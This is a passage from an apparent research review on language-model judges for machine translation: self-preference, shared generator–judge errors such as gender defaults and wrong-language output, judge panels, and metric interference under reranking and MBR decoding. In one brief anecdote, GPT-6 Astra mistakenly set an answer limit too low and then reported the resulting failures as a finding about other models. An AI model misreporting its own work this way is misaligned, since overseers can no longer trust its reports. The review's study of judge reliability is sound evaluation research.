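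The other main limit is that, with three models, the "consensus" on each one comes from only two peers. Both seem to favor themselves, so the formula probably overstates the bias. If both peers misread Bemba in the same way, a better translator could also look biased for disagreeing with them. The bias matters less when the judge isn't a contestant and the quality gaps are large. When the three models judged translations from Bemba by three weaker open models, they ranked them in the same order, with similar average ranks.

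### Self-scores compared with human judgment

Human ratings provide a more direct check. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoX*, built a test of 200 long professional texts for translation between Chinese and English. Their scoring method prompts a judge to find errors of accuracy, fluency and appropriateness, removes duplicates, and deducts points by severity. The judge sees no reference translation, but it does see a list of points written by experts, such as how to translate a particular legal term. On a sample of the texts, they compared three judges with human experts:

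| Scored by | Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations | Claude 4's | o3's | DeepSeek-R1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 61.35 | 57.45 | 51.70 | 51.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.66 | 67.90 | 62.96 | 67.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.70 | 64.86 | 62.50 | 63.04 |
| o3 | 74.96 | 71.10 | 77.54 | 72.78 |

All three judges gave higher scores than the experts did, so a high self-score alone doesn't show bias. The best comparison for o3 is with DeepSeek-R1, since the experts scored their translations almost equally. o3 scored itself 4.8 points above DeepSeek-R1, whereas both other judges scored DeepSeek-R1 higher. o3 also ranked itself first, although the experts ranked it third, almost 10 points behind Gemini.

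Gemini showed no sign of self-preference here. Both Gemini and the experts ranked its translations first, and it scored them 8 points higher than the experts did, compared with 10 to 17 points higher for the other translators' work. This differs from the result of Xu and colleagues, perhaps because Gemini is far better at Chinese than at Bemba, or because the experts' list left it less room for judgment. The list can't fully prevent self-preference, though, since o3 had the same list and still favoured its own translations. With only four translators and a sample of texts, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

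Another check could use tasks on which people still do better than models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. If a model preferred its own output to better human work on such a task, the quality of its output couldn't explain the preference. The model might still be a poor judge of this kind of work rather than favouring itself. Asking it to compare the human work with another model's output would help distinguish these explanations.

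An earlier round makes poor judgment quite plausible. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. It missed its own mistake, but nothing suggests it would have caught the same mistake in someone else's work.

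### Models that mark themselves down

Self-preference isn't universal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 general instructions, with pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. When three human experts grouped similar answers by quality, they agreed with this method on 79.8 percent of pairs, which is fairly good given that the team deliberately chose close cases.

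Each model then compared its own answer with an equally good one twice, with the order reversed the second time. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they took two equally good answers by other models, designated one in advance, and counted how often the judge chose that one both times. They defined the bias as the difference between the two rates.

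| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored the other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Llama-3.2-3B's neutral result doesn't show that it judges impartially, because it almost never chose the same answer when the order of the answers was swapped, so it had hardly any consistent preferences to measure.

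The method's baseline averages over answers by many models, so it can't correct for a judge's preference for a style it also writes in. A judge that favours bulleted lists and also writes them will choose its own answers unusually often, even if it would favour anyone else's bulleted lists just as much. Which answers count as equal also depends on the two scoring models' preferences.

One model's self-bias is a poor guide to that of related models. Claude Opus 4 had the largest self-bias in the translation experiment and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored itself in *Play Favorites*, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down more than any other model in this test. Differences in the tasks and measures may explain some of this contrast. But DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also differed widely, even though Yang and colleagues tested them in the same way.

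### Why a model might favor its own text

One possible cause of bias is that models recognize their own outputs. Xu and colleagues cite work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models can do this. A model that recognizes its own text could score it higher, or lower if its training rewarded self-criticism. Recognition could therefore help explain bias in either direction, but not why a particular model favours or penalizes its own text.

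Judges may also favour their own outputs because the wording is familiar. They tend to give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and a model's own wording usually is. UvA-MT is the extreme case because it scores only predictability. Familiarity would also explain why GPT and Claude judges favour models from their own families, which probably write much as they do. But if familiarity were the main cause, nearly every model should favour itself, and nine of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested did the opposite.

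To test the influence of style, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style before the judge saw them. With answers in an "attractive" style, the DBG score of the Llama-3.1-8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. Wording therefore seems to matter a good deal for chatbot answers. The test can't separate recognition from familiarity, because rewriting makes a text both harder to recognize and less predictable. Chen and colleagues also found that judges gave more attention (a measure of how much each word influences the model's processing) to their own answers. This could be part of what causes the preference, or another effect of familiar text.

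A model may also apply the same standards, and the same misunderstandings, when it writes and when it judges. A judge that thinks the Italian word "educato" means "educated" rather than "polite" would approve that mistake in another model's translation too, but its own translation is the most likely to match its understanding of the Italian.

This fits a pattern in the translation results that repetitive source texts can't explain. When the models judged translations of human-written texts, their self-bias was −0.30, −0.44 and −0.30 for translations into English, and −0.11, 0.05 and 0.10 for translations from English. This difference is to be expected if a model that misreads a Bemba source misreads it again when judging the translation, since it rarely misreads an English source.

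Shared misunderstanding is therefore the most likely main cause of self-preference in translations from languages the models know poorly, while style probably matters more for chatbot answers. To test this, another model could reword the English translations without changing their meaning. A preference based on recognition or familiarity should then shrink, while one based on misreading the Bemba should remain.

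### How much the bias can be reduced

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the judge compare answers directly. Instead of scoring each answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, the judge chose the better answer on each of the five, and the majority decided. The idea is that a familiar style can raise all five separate scores but has less influence when the judge must choose the more accurate answer. The change reduced bias by 31.5 percent on average among strongly biased models, without making them noticeably worse at recognizing clearly better answers. A reduction of that size would lower LongCat's bias from 0.307 to about 0.21, which is still large. Because the new procedure also replaces separate scores with direct comparisons, the five categories may not account for the whole reduction.

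A developer who has human ratings for some of the outputs can instead estimate the bonus the judge gives its own outputs and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend. This corrects comparisons between the judge's model and other models, provided that new outputs resemble the rated ones. It doesn't help a model choose among its own candidate translations. A bonus that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their order, so a model with a strong self-preference could still be good at reranking its own work. Reranking could also go badly when the average bonus is zero, if the model approves its worst mistakes and is too hard on its best work.

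When no human ratings are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using a panel of judges from several model families. This should dilute each family's favouritism, but it won't remove errors that the families share.

Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. This may be less of an improvement than it seems. Self-preference may have fallen because the models now write in much the same way, and they may also make more of the same mistakes.

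## Errors that generator and judge share

A judge that shows no favoritism can still approve bad translations if it shares the translator's misunderstanding. Suppose three unrelated models all take the Italian "educato" to mean "educated" rather than "polite". Each translates "Mario è educato" as "Mario is educated" and gives all three translations full marks. A test for self-preference would find nothing, because no model scores its own translation above the others, but every score is wrong.

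Models from different companies can share blind spots for several reasons. They learn from much the same public text, so a language that is scarce online is scarce for all of them. They may also start from the same base model. In Lavie and colleagues' list of 2025 judges, at least 12 of the 48 use XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from Meta. These include COMET-22, YiSi-1 and both SENTINEL probes. If XLM-RoBERTa represents two words almost identically, every judge built on it will struggle to tell them apart. Models can also share a bias because they learned the same convention, even if none of them lacks any knowledge. If most Italian texts about unnamed professors use the masculine form, the generator and the judge both learn to favor it.

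### Tests built around a known error

Agreement with human ratings on ordinary output reveals little about any one of these errors, because each is fairly rare. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, which are collections of translations with a known fault, and check whether judges' scores fall. An earlier set, ACES, covered 68 kinds of error and found that reference-free judges had particular trouble with text in the wrong language. WMT has judges score new challenge sets alongside its main test data, and WMT's *Task description* for 2026 invites them again. Researchers submitted four in 2025:

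| Set | Contents | Language pairs | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDrift | Translations that start well, then leave the source behind | 3 | 3,326 |
| GAMBIT+ | Pairs of translations that differ only in gender | 33 | 289,443 |
| MSLC25 | Very poor translations, empty texts, wrong languages | 2 | 369 |
| SSA-MTE | Human-rated translations involving African languages | 11 | 12,769 |

CoDrift tests judges on translations that add text with no basis in the source, such as translating "Non parliamo italiano" as "We don't speak Italian, but our hotel serves breakfast until ten." Its builders had a language model write several continuations for each source sentence, varying their length and how far they strayed from the topic. Lavie and colleagues report that COMETKiwi, MetricX and another QE judge, ReMedy, often give such translations high scores, but they don't give a failure rate. The set therefore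 shows that the weakness exists but not how often it matters in practice. When a generator adds unsupported text, that text is usually fluent, so a judge that favors fluent text will accept it.

Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, tested a more extreme version by pairing Chinese text with an empty source, so none of the "translation" had any basis. They used ten punctuation marks, ten words, ten phrases and ten longer passages. One judge, a prompted Gemma 3 27B, gave all 40 its lowest score. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, a trained judge that compares each translation with two alternatives, gave some of the longer passages scores near the middle of the range they use for real translations.

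Knowles and colleagues also collected output from six stages in the training of a Japanese–Chinese translation system. The earliest output is almost entirely unreadable, but UvA-MT scored it about as high as the systems in the WMT competition. COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 also had some difficulty ordering the worst stages. Repetition may explain UvA-MT's high score, because half-trained systems tend to repeat themselves and repeated words are easy to predict. A judge that scores by probability would then give high scores to the same repetition that a generator tends to produce. Self-preference can't be the reason, because UvA-MT didn't write any of this text.

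### The masculine default

The English word "academic" doesn't show gender, but an Italian translator has to choose between "accademico" and "accademica" or rephrase. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) used such words to test 11 QE judges on translations from English into eight languages. Professional translators had written a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence that differed only in the gendered words, so any difference in score came from gender.

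When the source text left gender open, most judges scored the masculine translation higher than the feminine one, though neither was wrong. A developer who filtered translations with a cut-off of 0.8 on one CometKiwi-XXL model would therefore keep 75 percent of the masculine Italian translations and 63 percent of the feminine ones. Most judges also scored gender-neutral wording below gendered wording.

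When the source makes the gender clear, one version is a mistranslation. Zaranis and colleagues counted an error whenever a judge failed to score the correct version higher, including ties. They ran the test once with the gender clue, such as "her", in the same sentence and once with it in the sentence before. The ratio in the table is the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men.

| Judge | Errors, clue in same sentence | Ratio | Errors, clue in previous sentence | Ratio |
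|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 11% | 1.70 | 28% | 0.84 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 2.20 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 8% | 1.32 | 20% | 4.97 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 44% | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | 88% | 1.22 |

COMETKiwi's even-handed result in the last column depends on how the context was supplied. These judges expect a source and a translation, so the researchers had attached the English context to both. When they translated the context attached to the translation, COMETKiwi's error rate fell from 28 to 19 percent, but the ratio rose from 0.84 to 6.68, so anyone choosing a setup by overall error rate alone would have picked the more biased one. For the judges as a group, most of the improvement from translated context was on sentences about men.

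Tower, the open translation model, also favors masculine forms. When the source left the gender open, its translations matched the masculine reference far more often than the feminine one. If a generator writes "accademico" by default and a judge prefers "accademico" by default, a sentence about a woman can pass through both with the wrong word. Zaranis and colleagues didn't measure how often the two errors occur on the same sentence, which would be the most direct evidence that generator and judge share them. They did find that when the translations came from Google Translate instead of people, judges still made more errors on sentences about women.

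GAMBIT+ tests the open case on a much larger scale, with more than 8,500 source texts for each language pair. The sources, in English, Turkish or Finnish, mention an occupation without specifying gender, while all 11 target languages mark gender. Lavie and colleagues report that all ten judges in the analysis scored masculine and feminine versions differently, by a statistically significant margin. With this many texts, even a trivial difference would be significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. On a normalized scale, the gap averaged over 100 percent for UvA-MT and over 70 percent for rankedCOMET, but less than 4 percent for Polycand and a related judge, Polyic. Because rankedCOMET replaces COMET-22's scores with ranks, it may exaggerate small differences.

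Most of the judges favored masculine versions overall, but they often favored feminine ones for nursing, midwifery and cleaning jobs. This suggests that they learned both a general masculine default and which gender usually holds each job. Generators can learn both biases from the same texts.

But a small gap doesn't prove that a judge handles gender well. Mistral 7B had almost no gap on open sentences in the earlier study, largely because it barely distinguishes the versions. When the clue was in the previous sentence, it gave the right and wrong versions the same score 85 percent of the time.

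### Literal translations and scarce languages

Some shared errors involve meaning that a literal translation leaves out. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) studied 71 lines that Russian speakers still quote from five Soviet comedies. The lines came from online polls of fans' favorites, so the researchers didn't pick the hard cases themselves.

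In one film, a kindergarten director playing the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a mock-menacing rhymed couplet. Language models almost always translated it into accurate but plain prose, which lost the joke. When Claude Opus 5.5 had an explanation of why the line matters, its translation rhymed, ending with "and piglets? Oh, I know my stuff!" to match "gruff".

Reference-free trained judges didn't track human ratings of these lines. They did no better when they scored the quoted passages alone, so the failure can't be explained by a film's thousands of ordinary lines burying a few bad ones in the average. Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marmonier and colleagues in which QE judges and smaller language models scored literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones. A judge with this bias will overrate a generator that translates idioms word for word.

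Missing skill doesn't fully explain the errors, because current models wrote much better translations when they had a human-checked explanation of each line. Their own explanations helped less. A prompted judge that scored each line against a human-approved reference and explanation tracked human ratings, but one that read the whole translation without this help did not. The generator and the judge both seem unable to notice unaided that a line is special. This evidence comes from a narrow sample of five comedies from one period, which the researchers chose as an extreme case.

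A judge's biases can be more visible on easy tests, because there are fewer real errors to outweigh them. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that WMT's 2024 test is nearly solved for widely used languages. Differences in xCOMET scores there reflect the metric's bias toward certain words more than translation errors.

In languages with little training text, the generator and the judge may both know too little of the language. SSA-MTE consists of real output from six translation systems, with human ratings of how well each translation preserves the meaning. Most judges' scores correlated below 0.4 with these ratings, and only around 0.1 for Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry, did about as well as the string-based metric chrF.

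Judges' ratings are least informative in the languages where generators most need checking. But a low correlation doesn't by itself show that judge and generator share an error, since noise in the judge's scores would also lower it. Evidence of a shared error in Emakhuwa would have to show that judges approve the particular mistakes that generators make.

### Wrong languages at WMT25

At WMT in 2025, the output of real systems provided an unplanned test of this kind. Some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, some wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, and some produced a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal.

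The WMT25 organisers used automatic judges to decide which translation systems people should rate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its rankings might favor systems that choose their outputs by a judge's score. The automatic filter also flagged no major problem with systems that produced output in the wrong language, and those systems went through to human rating.

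Lavie and colleagues call a translation catastrophic if people scored it below 10 out of 100, and they tested how well judges detect such translations. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Judge | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
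| Polyic-3 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| SENTINEL-CAND | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| SENTINEL-SRC | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The Arabic scores make the judges look much better than they are. SENTINEL-SRC gets an F1 of 0.76 without access to the translation. A rule that flags every translation has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of translations that are catastrophic, so it would also score 0.76 if about 61 percent of the Egyptian Arabic translations were catastrophic. Nineteen of the 45 judges scored exactly 0.76, so flagging everything was probably the best they could do. If so, GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi improve on flagging everything by only 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the second annotator.

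The test also makes the judges look better than they would in practice, because Lavie and colleagues chose each judge's cut-off using human ratings of the same translations, which a user wouldn't have. They don't say whether they tuned the second annotator's cut-off too. If they didn't, the annotator's lead over the judges is larger than it appears.

People don't have this advantage for every kind of bad translation. For English into Russian, where output in the wrong language wasn't the main problem, the second annotator scored only 0.13, slightly below GPT-4.1's 0.15. Two people can easily disagree about whether a poor Russian translation deserves 8 points or 20, but they seldom disagree about a text in the wrong language.

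Knowles and colleagues point to a likely reason why automatic judges miss translations in the wrong script or language variety. Some judges don't take into account which language was requested, and they compare texts through representations of meaning that are similar across languages. Such a judge can accept Serbian in Latin script when Cyrillic was requested, because the meaning is right. This is more a gap in the judge's design than a failure of understanding, and a few lines of code can check the alphabet. Egyptian Arabic is harder to check for because it shares a script and much of its vocabulary with Standard Arabic.

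The alphabet may not explain all the Serbian failures. A Latin-script translation shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF should detect it easily, but it scored only 0.17. Perhaps many of the catastrophic translations had other faults, or raters forgave some of the Latin text. Lavie and colleagues don't break the failures down, so it isn't clear how many a simple alphabet check would have caught.

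### Whether stronger models err more alike

The challenge sets show that some judges miss specific errors. To measure how often models make the same errors in general, researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether two wrong answers are the same.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate models agree whenever both are right. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. On one leaderboard, the actual rate was 60 percent. The rate was substantially higher for pairs of models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher for pairs of accurate models.

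*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that covers all the questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. If each is right on 80 percent of questions with four options, they would both be right on 64 percent. They would both be wrong on 4 percent and pick the same wrong option on a third of those, for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is 0.42. Two models that are each 95 percent accurate and agree on 92 percent have a similarity of only 0.17, although they agree more often. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of only its chosen answer.

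By this measure too, models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is worrying if better judges are supposed to solve the problem, but part of the trend has a more innocent explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that strong models may prefer those. Strong models also fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would also make errors look more similar, because two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Except where the key is wrong, these explanations don't make the judge any safer, because a judge needs to resist tempting wrong answers.

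Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. The judge and two contestants are all 80 percent accurate. The first contestant's errors are unrelated to the judge's, so the judge accepts 65 percent of its answers, as in the calculation above. The second contestant and the judge are both right on 70 percent of questions and both wrong on 10 percent, and they choose the same wrong option on 6 percent of all questions, so the judge accepts 76 percent of its answers. The judge therefore scores two equally accurate models 11 points apart, even though neither of them is the judge itself.

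*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that, across its judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's received higher scores than their accuracy explained. In one of the experiments, Gemma 2 27B judged about 8,700 answers from each of 38 other models, including the base model it was built on. Self-preference could then be partly an extreme case of a wider preference for similar models.

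Multiple-choice results may not carry over to translation, where there are many acceptable answers and many ways to be wrong. In the gender tests, larger CometKiwi models and larger prompted models preferred masculine versions more strongly when the source left the gender open. But when the sentence contained a clue, the largest CometKiwi made the fewest errors of all 11 judges. Greater capability seems to help a judge use the evidence it has, but also to strengthen its default when there is none.

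### Panels of judges from different developers

The usual remedy for shared errors is to combine judges from several companies. This has some merit, because models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers, and the wrong-language results show that judges are good at different languages. Polyic-3 was the best judge for Bhojpuri and a poor one for Serbian, while GPT-4.1 was the reverse.

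A panel of judges helps only if enough of its members catch the error. Suppose each of three judges misses 30 percent of bad translations and their misses are independent. A majority vote then misses only 22 percent. But if each judge misses 70 percent, the vote misses 78 percent, which is worse than any one judge. Averaging scores has a similar weakness. If one judge gives a translation in the wrong language 0 out of 100 and two others give it 90, the average is 60, close to the score WMT labels "good".

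Only five of the 45 judges had F1 scores above 0.56 for Serbian: GPT-4.1, Claude 4, UvA-MT, DeepSeek V3 and Cohere's Command A. They might make a good panel for Serbian because they come from different developers, but GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Command A all scored below 0.40 for Bhojpuri. F1 scores don't measure whether these judges miss the same translations, so they aren't enough to determine how well the panel would do. They do show that the best panel differs by language, and a developer would need human ratings to choose it.

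Flagging a translation when any single judge objects avoids the majority problem. Three independent judges that each miss 70 percent of bad translations would together miss only 34 percent. However, this also produces more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 10 percent of good translations, the panel flags 27 percent of them. This can be worthwhile when the flags only decide what a person reads next. If all three judges miss the same translations, the panel catches no more of them than one judge would.

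Gender bias is harder for a panel to correct because the judges err in the same direction. When the clue to gender was in the previous sentence, prompted models from Mistral, Google, Meta and OpenAI all made more errors on sentences about women, with ratios from 1.2 to 2.7. Averaging their scores would leave much the same bias. Choosing the most accurate model from each company may not help either, if accurate models share more errors even across companies.

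Giving a judge different evidence may help more than adding another judge. GEMBA-v2 combined ten answers but scored only 0.29 at finding catastrophic Serbian translations. TASER scored 0.23 without a reference and 0.56 with one, though the two versions may differ in other ways. MetricX-25 scored 0.51 with or without a reference, so a reference doesn't help every judge catch these failures.

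## Choosing outputs by the judge's score

Using a judge's score to choose among candidate translations requires no references or further training, and it often improves the output. It also changes what the score means, because the judge is then scoring a translation it helped select.

### Reranking and MBR decoding on four candidates

Suppose a model writes four translations of "Non parliamo italiano." Reranking keeps the one that a QE judge scores highest. MBR decoding, short for minimum Bayes risk decoding, uses a metric that normally needs a reference. The metric compares each candidate with every other candidate as if the other one were the reference, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest average similarity. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

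| Candidate | Judge's score | Similarity to 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We don't speak Italian. | 90 | – | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 2. We do not speak Italian. | 92 | 0.95 | – | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 3. We can't speak Italian. | 84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | – | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 4. I don't speak Spanish! | 35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | – | 0.37 |

Reranking keeps the second candidate and MBR decoding keeps the first. Both reject the Spanish mistake, reranking because it doesn't match the source and MBR decoding because no other candidate resembles it. If most candidates had contained "Spanish", only reranking could still have rejected the mistake, provided the judge was good at Italian. MBR decoding also takes more computation. With 20 candidates, it needs 380 comparisons, while reranking needs 20 scores.

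### Results in human evaluations

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier studies in which human raters preferred translations chosen by metric-guided methods, such as MBR decoding, to those from ordinary methods that generate a single translation.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, tested reranking with very large pools. Qwen2.5 models of five sizes wrote up to 1,024 translations of each passage, and COMETKiwi picked one. Four bilingual annotators then gave ESA scores to 50 English–Japanese passages for each model size:

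| Model size (parameters) | Single translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

With 1,024 candidates, every model beat a single translation from the next larger model. The largest model scored one point above the human references, which averaged 73.5, but a lead that small on 50 passages means little.

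These gains probably overstate what most users would see. The single translation was sampled at random, with settings that allow quite unlikely words. Many users run a model with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and usually gives a better translation than a random sample. Some of the gain would therefore come from making up for the lower quality of random sampling.

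A small model sampling at random writes many broken translations, and trained judges are better at rejecting those than at ranking good ones. This would explain why COMETKiwi helped this much even though it could barely rank systems in the 2025 competition. It would also explain why the stronger models, which write fewer broken translations, gained less.

Automatic scores suggest that most of the benefit may come from the first few candidates. For English–Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter model's xCOMET score rose by 3.4 points between one candidate and eight, then by another 2.1 between eight and 1,024. On ReMedy, a judge less closely related to COMETKiwi, the gains were 2.0 and 0.4. The later xCOMET gain could therefore reflect biases that xCOMET shares with COMETKiwi, although ReMedy may be poor at distinguishing between good translations. The annotators rated only single translations and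 the best of 1,024, so their scores can't show whether quality improved between eight candidates and 1,024.

Results were worse for English–Icelandic, the only pair in the study with little training text. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) fell significantly for every model except the largest, while all the trained metrics rose. Tan and colleagues had no human ratings for Icelandic, but they found that the translations often switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese, which readers are unlikely to consider an improvement.

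### What the score means after it has chosen

Pombal and colleagues studied metric interference by evaluating systems with the metrics that had chosen their outputs. Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower, generated 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English passage in WMT's 2023 test set, and MBR decoding chose one. They repeated this with different metrics and compared the results with greedy decoding. In the table, BLEURT is another trained metric that uses a reference, and a lower MetricX score is better.

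| How the system chose | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

On each of the three metrics, the system that used that metric to choose its outputs scored highest. Choosing outputs by COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. People prefer the system with a COMET-22 lead of that size more than 90 percent of the time, but that figure comes from comparing systems that hadn't used COMET-22 to choose their outputs.

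The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. In Tan and colleagues' test, people preferred translations from small reranked models to those from larger models, even though the small models' translations scored lower on chrF and BLEU. MetricX scores also improved when either COMET-22 or BLEURT was used to choose the outputs, so the translations may well have got better. But choosing by either metric lowered the score on the other. From these scores alone, a developer couldn't tell which system was better, or by how much either one beat greedy decoding.

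Language-model judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate other models' outputs, for MBR decoding from Chinese into English. Its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET-22 fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Choosing by Prometheus did improve the score from InstructScore, another language-model judge, from −6.07 to −5.99, but choosing by COMET-22 improved it more, to −5.83.

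The averages don't show that choosing by COMET-22 distorted some passages' scores more than others. As a baseline, Pombal and colleagues compared greedy translations by the 70-billion-parameter Tower with those by the 7-billion one. COMET-22 and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70 percent of passages. When the researchers compared the smaller model's COMET-chosen translations with its greedy ones, the two metrics still agreed on about 63 percent of passages, but on roughly a third COMET-22 went up while chrF went down. A developer could ask people to review that third first, to find out whether the higher COMET-22 scores came from better wording or from a weakness in the metric.

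The same distortion appears when COMET-22's scores are compared with human ratings. Pombal and colleagues compared two systems on English–Chinese translation in WMT's 2024 competition. One was GPT-4, which people had rated best, and the other was a 70-billion-parameter Tower model that used COMET-22 for MBR decoding. They measured each one's lead over the same four systems, none of which had used COMET-22. For a given lead in human scores, COMET-22 gave Tower a larger lead than it gave GPT-4. Automatic metrics ranked this version of Tower first in all 11 language pairs that year, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

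### Why a second metric can be misled too

The usual advice is to choose with one metric and evaluate with another. This works only if the second metric doesn't share the first one's errors. In the earlier model of a score as quality plus error, suppose two judges have errors that vary as much as quality does and correlate at 0.5. The first judge picks the best of 20 candidates. On average, the winner's quality is 1.32 standard deviations above the mean, but the first judge's score shows a lead of 2.64. The second judge's score shows a lead of 1.98, which is 50 percent too large. It would show the true lead of 1.32 on average only if its errors were unrelated to the first judge's.

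COMET-22 and BLEURT come close to this situation. Their passage scores correlate at 0.75, which Pombal and colleagues attribute to similar training data and architectures. Selecting translations by BLEURT score raised COMET-22's scores relative to chrF in much the same way as selecting by COMET-22 did, but less strongly, even though COMET-22's average fell slightly for English–Chinese. In the other language pairs they tested, selecting by either metric raised the other's average, which a developer would naturally take as confirmation that the translations had improved.

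The effect is milder when a judge filters training data instead of choosing outputs. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs, chosen from 10 million either at random or by their COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scores. For English–Chinese, each judge again favored the model trained on its own selection. COMETKiwi gave that model 72.99, compared with 72.08 for the one trained on MetricX's selection. But the model trained on random pairs scored far lower, at 67.79, and filtering by COMETKiwi instead of at random also raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. Filtering by COMETKiwi improved every metric in every language pair they tested, so filtering very probably helped. It is much less certain which judge filters best, because each judge's small preference for its own selection is enough to change the order.

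### A second judge from another company

*MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates classical Sanskrit verse into English in several steps, using models from Google's Gemma family. A Gemma model also acts as the routing judge, which picks between drafts and sends weak ones back for revision. A model from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, acts as the reporting judge and scores only the finished translations. Both judges list errors using the same prompt, and a program deducts 25, 5 or 1 points per error, depending on severity.

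The team tested 12 versions of the system on 1,000 verses. In every version, the routing judge gave higher scores than the reporting judge, by 1.94 to 6.79 points. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-preference, but the pattern suggests something else for much of it:

| Version | Reporting judge's average | Routing judge's extra points |
|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 85.27 | 2.84 |
| Single translation with a grammatical guide | 85.23 | 1.94 |
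| Best of five translations | 85.58 | 6.79 |
| Translation with general self-revision | 85.39 | 5.65 |
| Full system | 85.90 | 5.43 |

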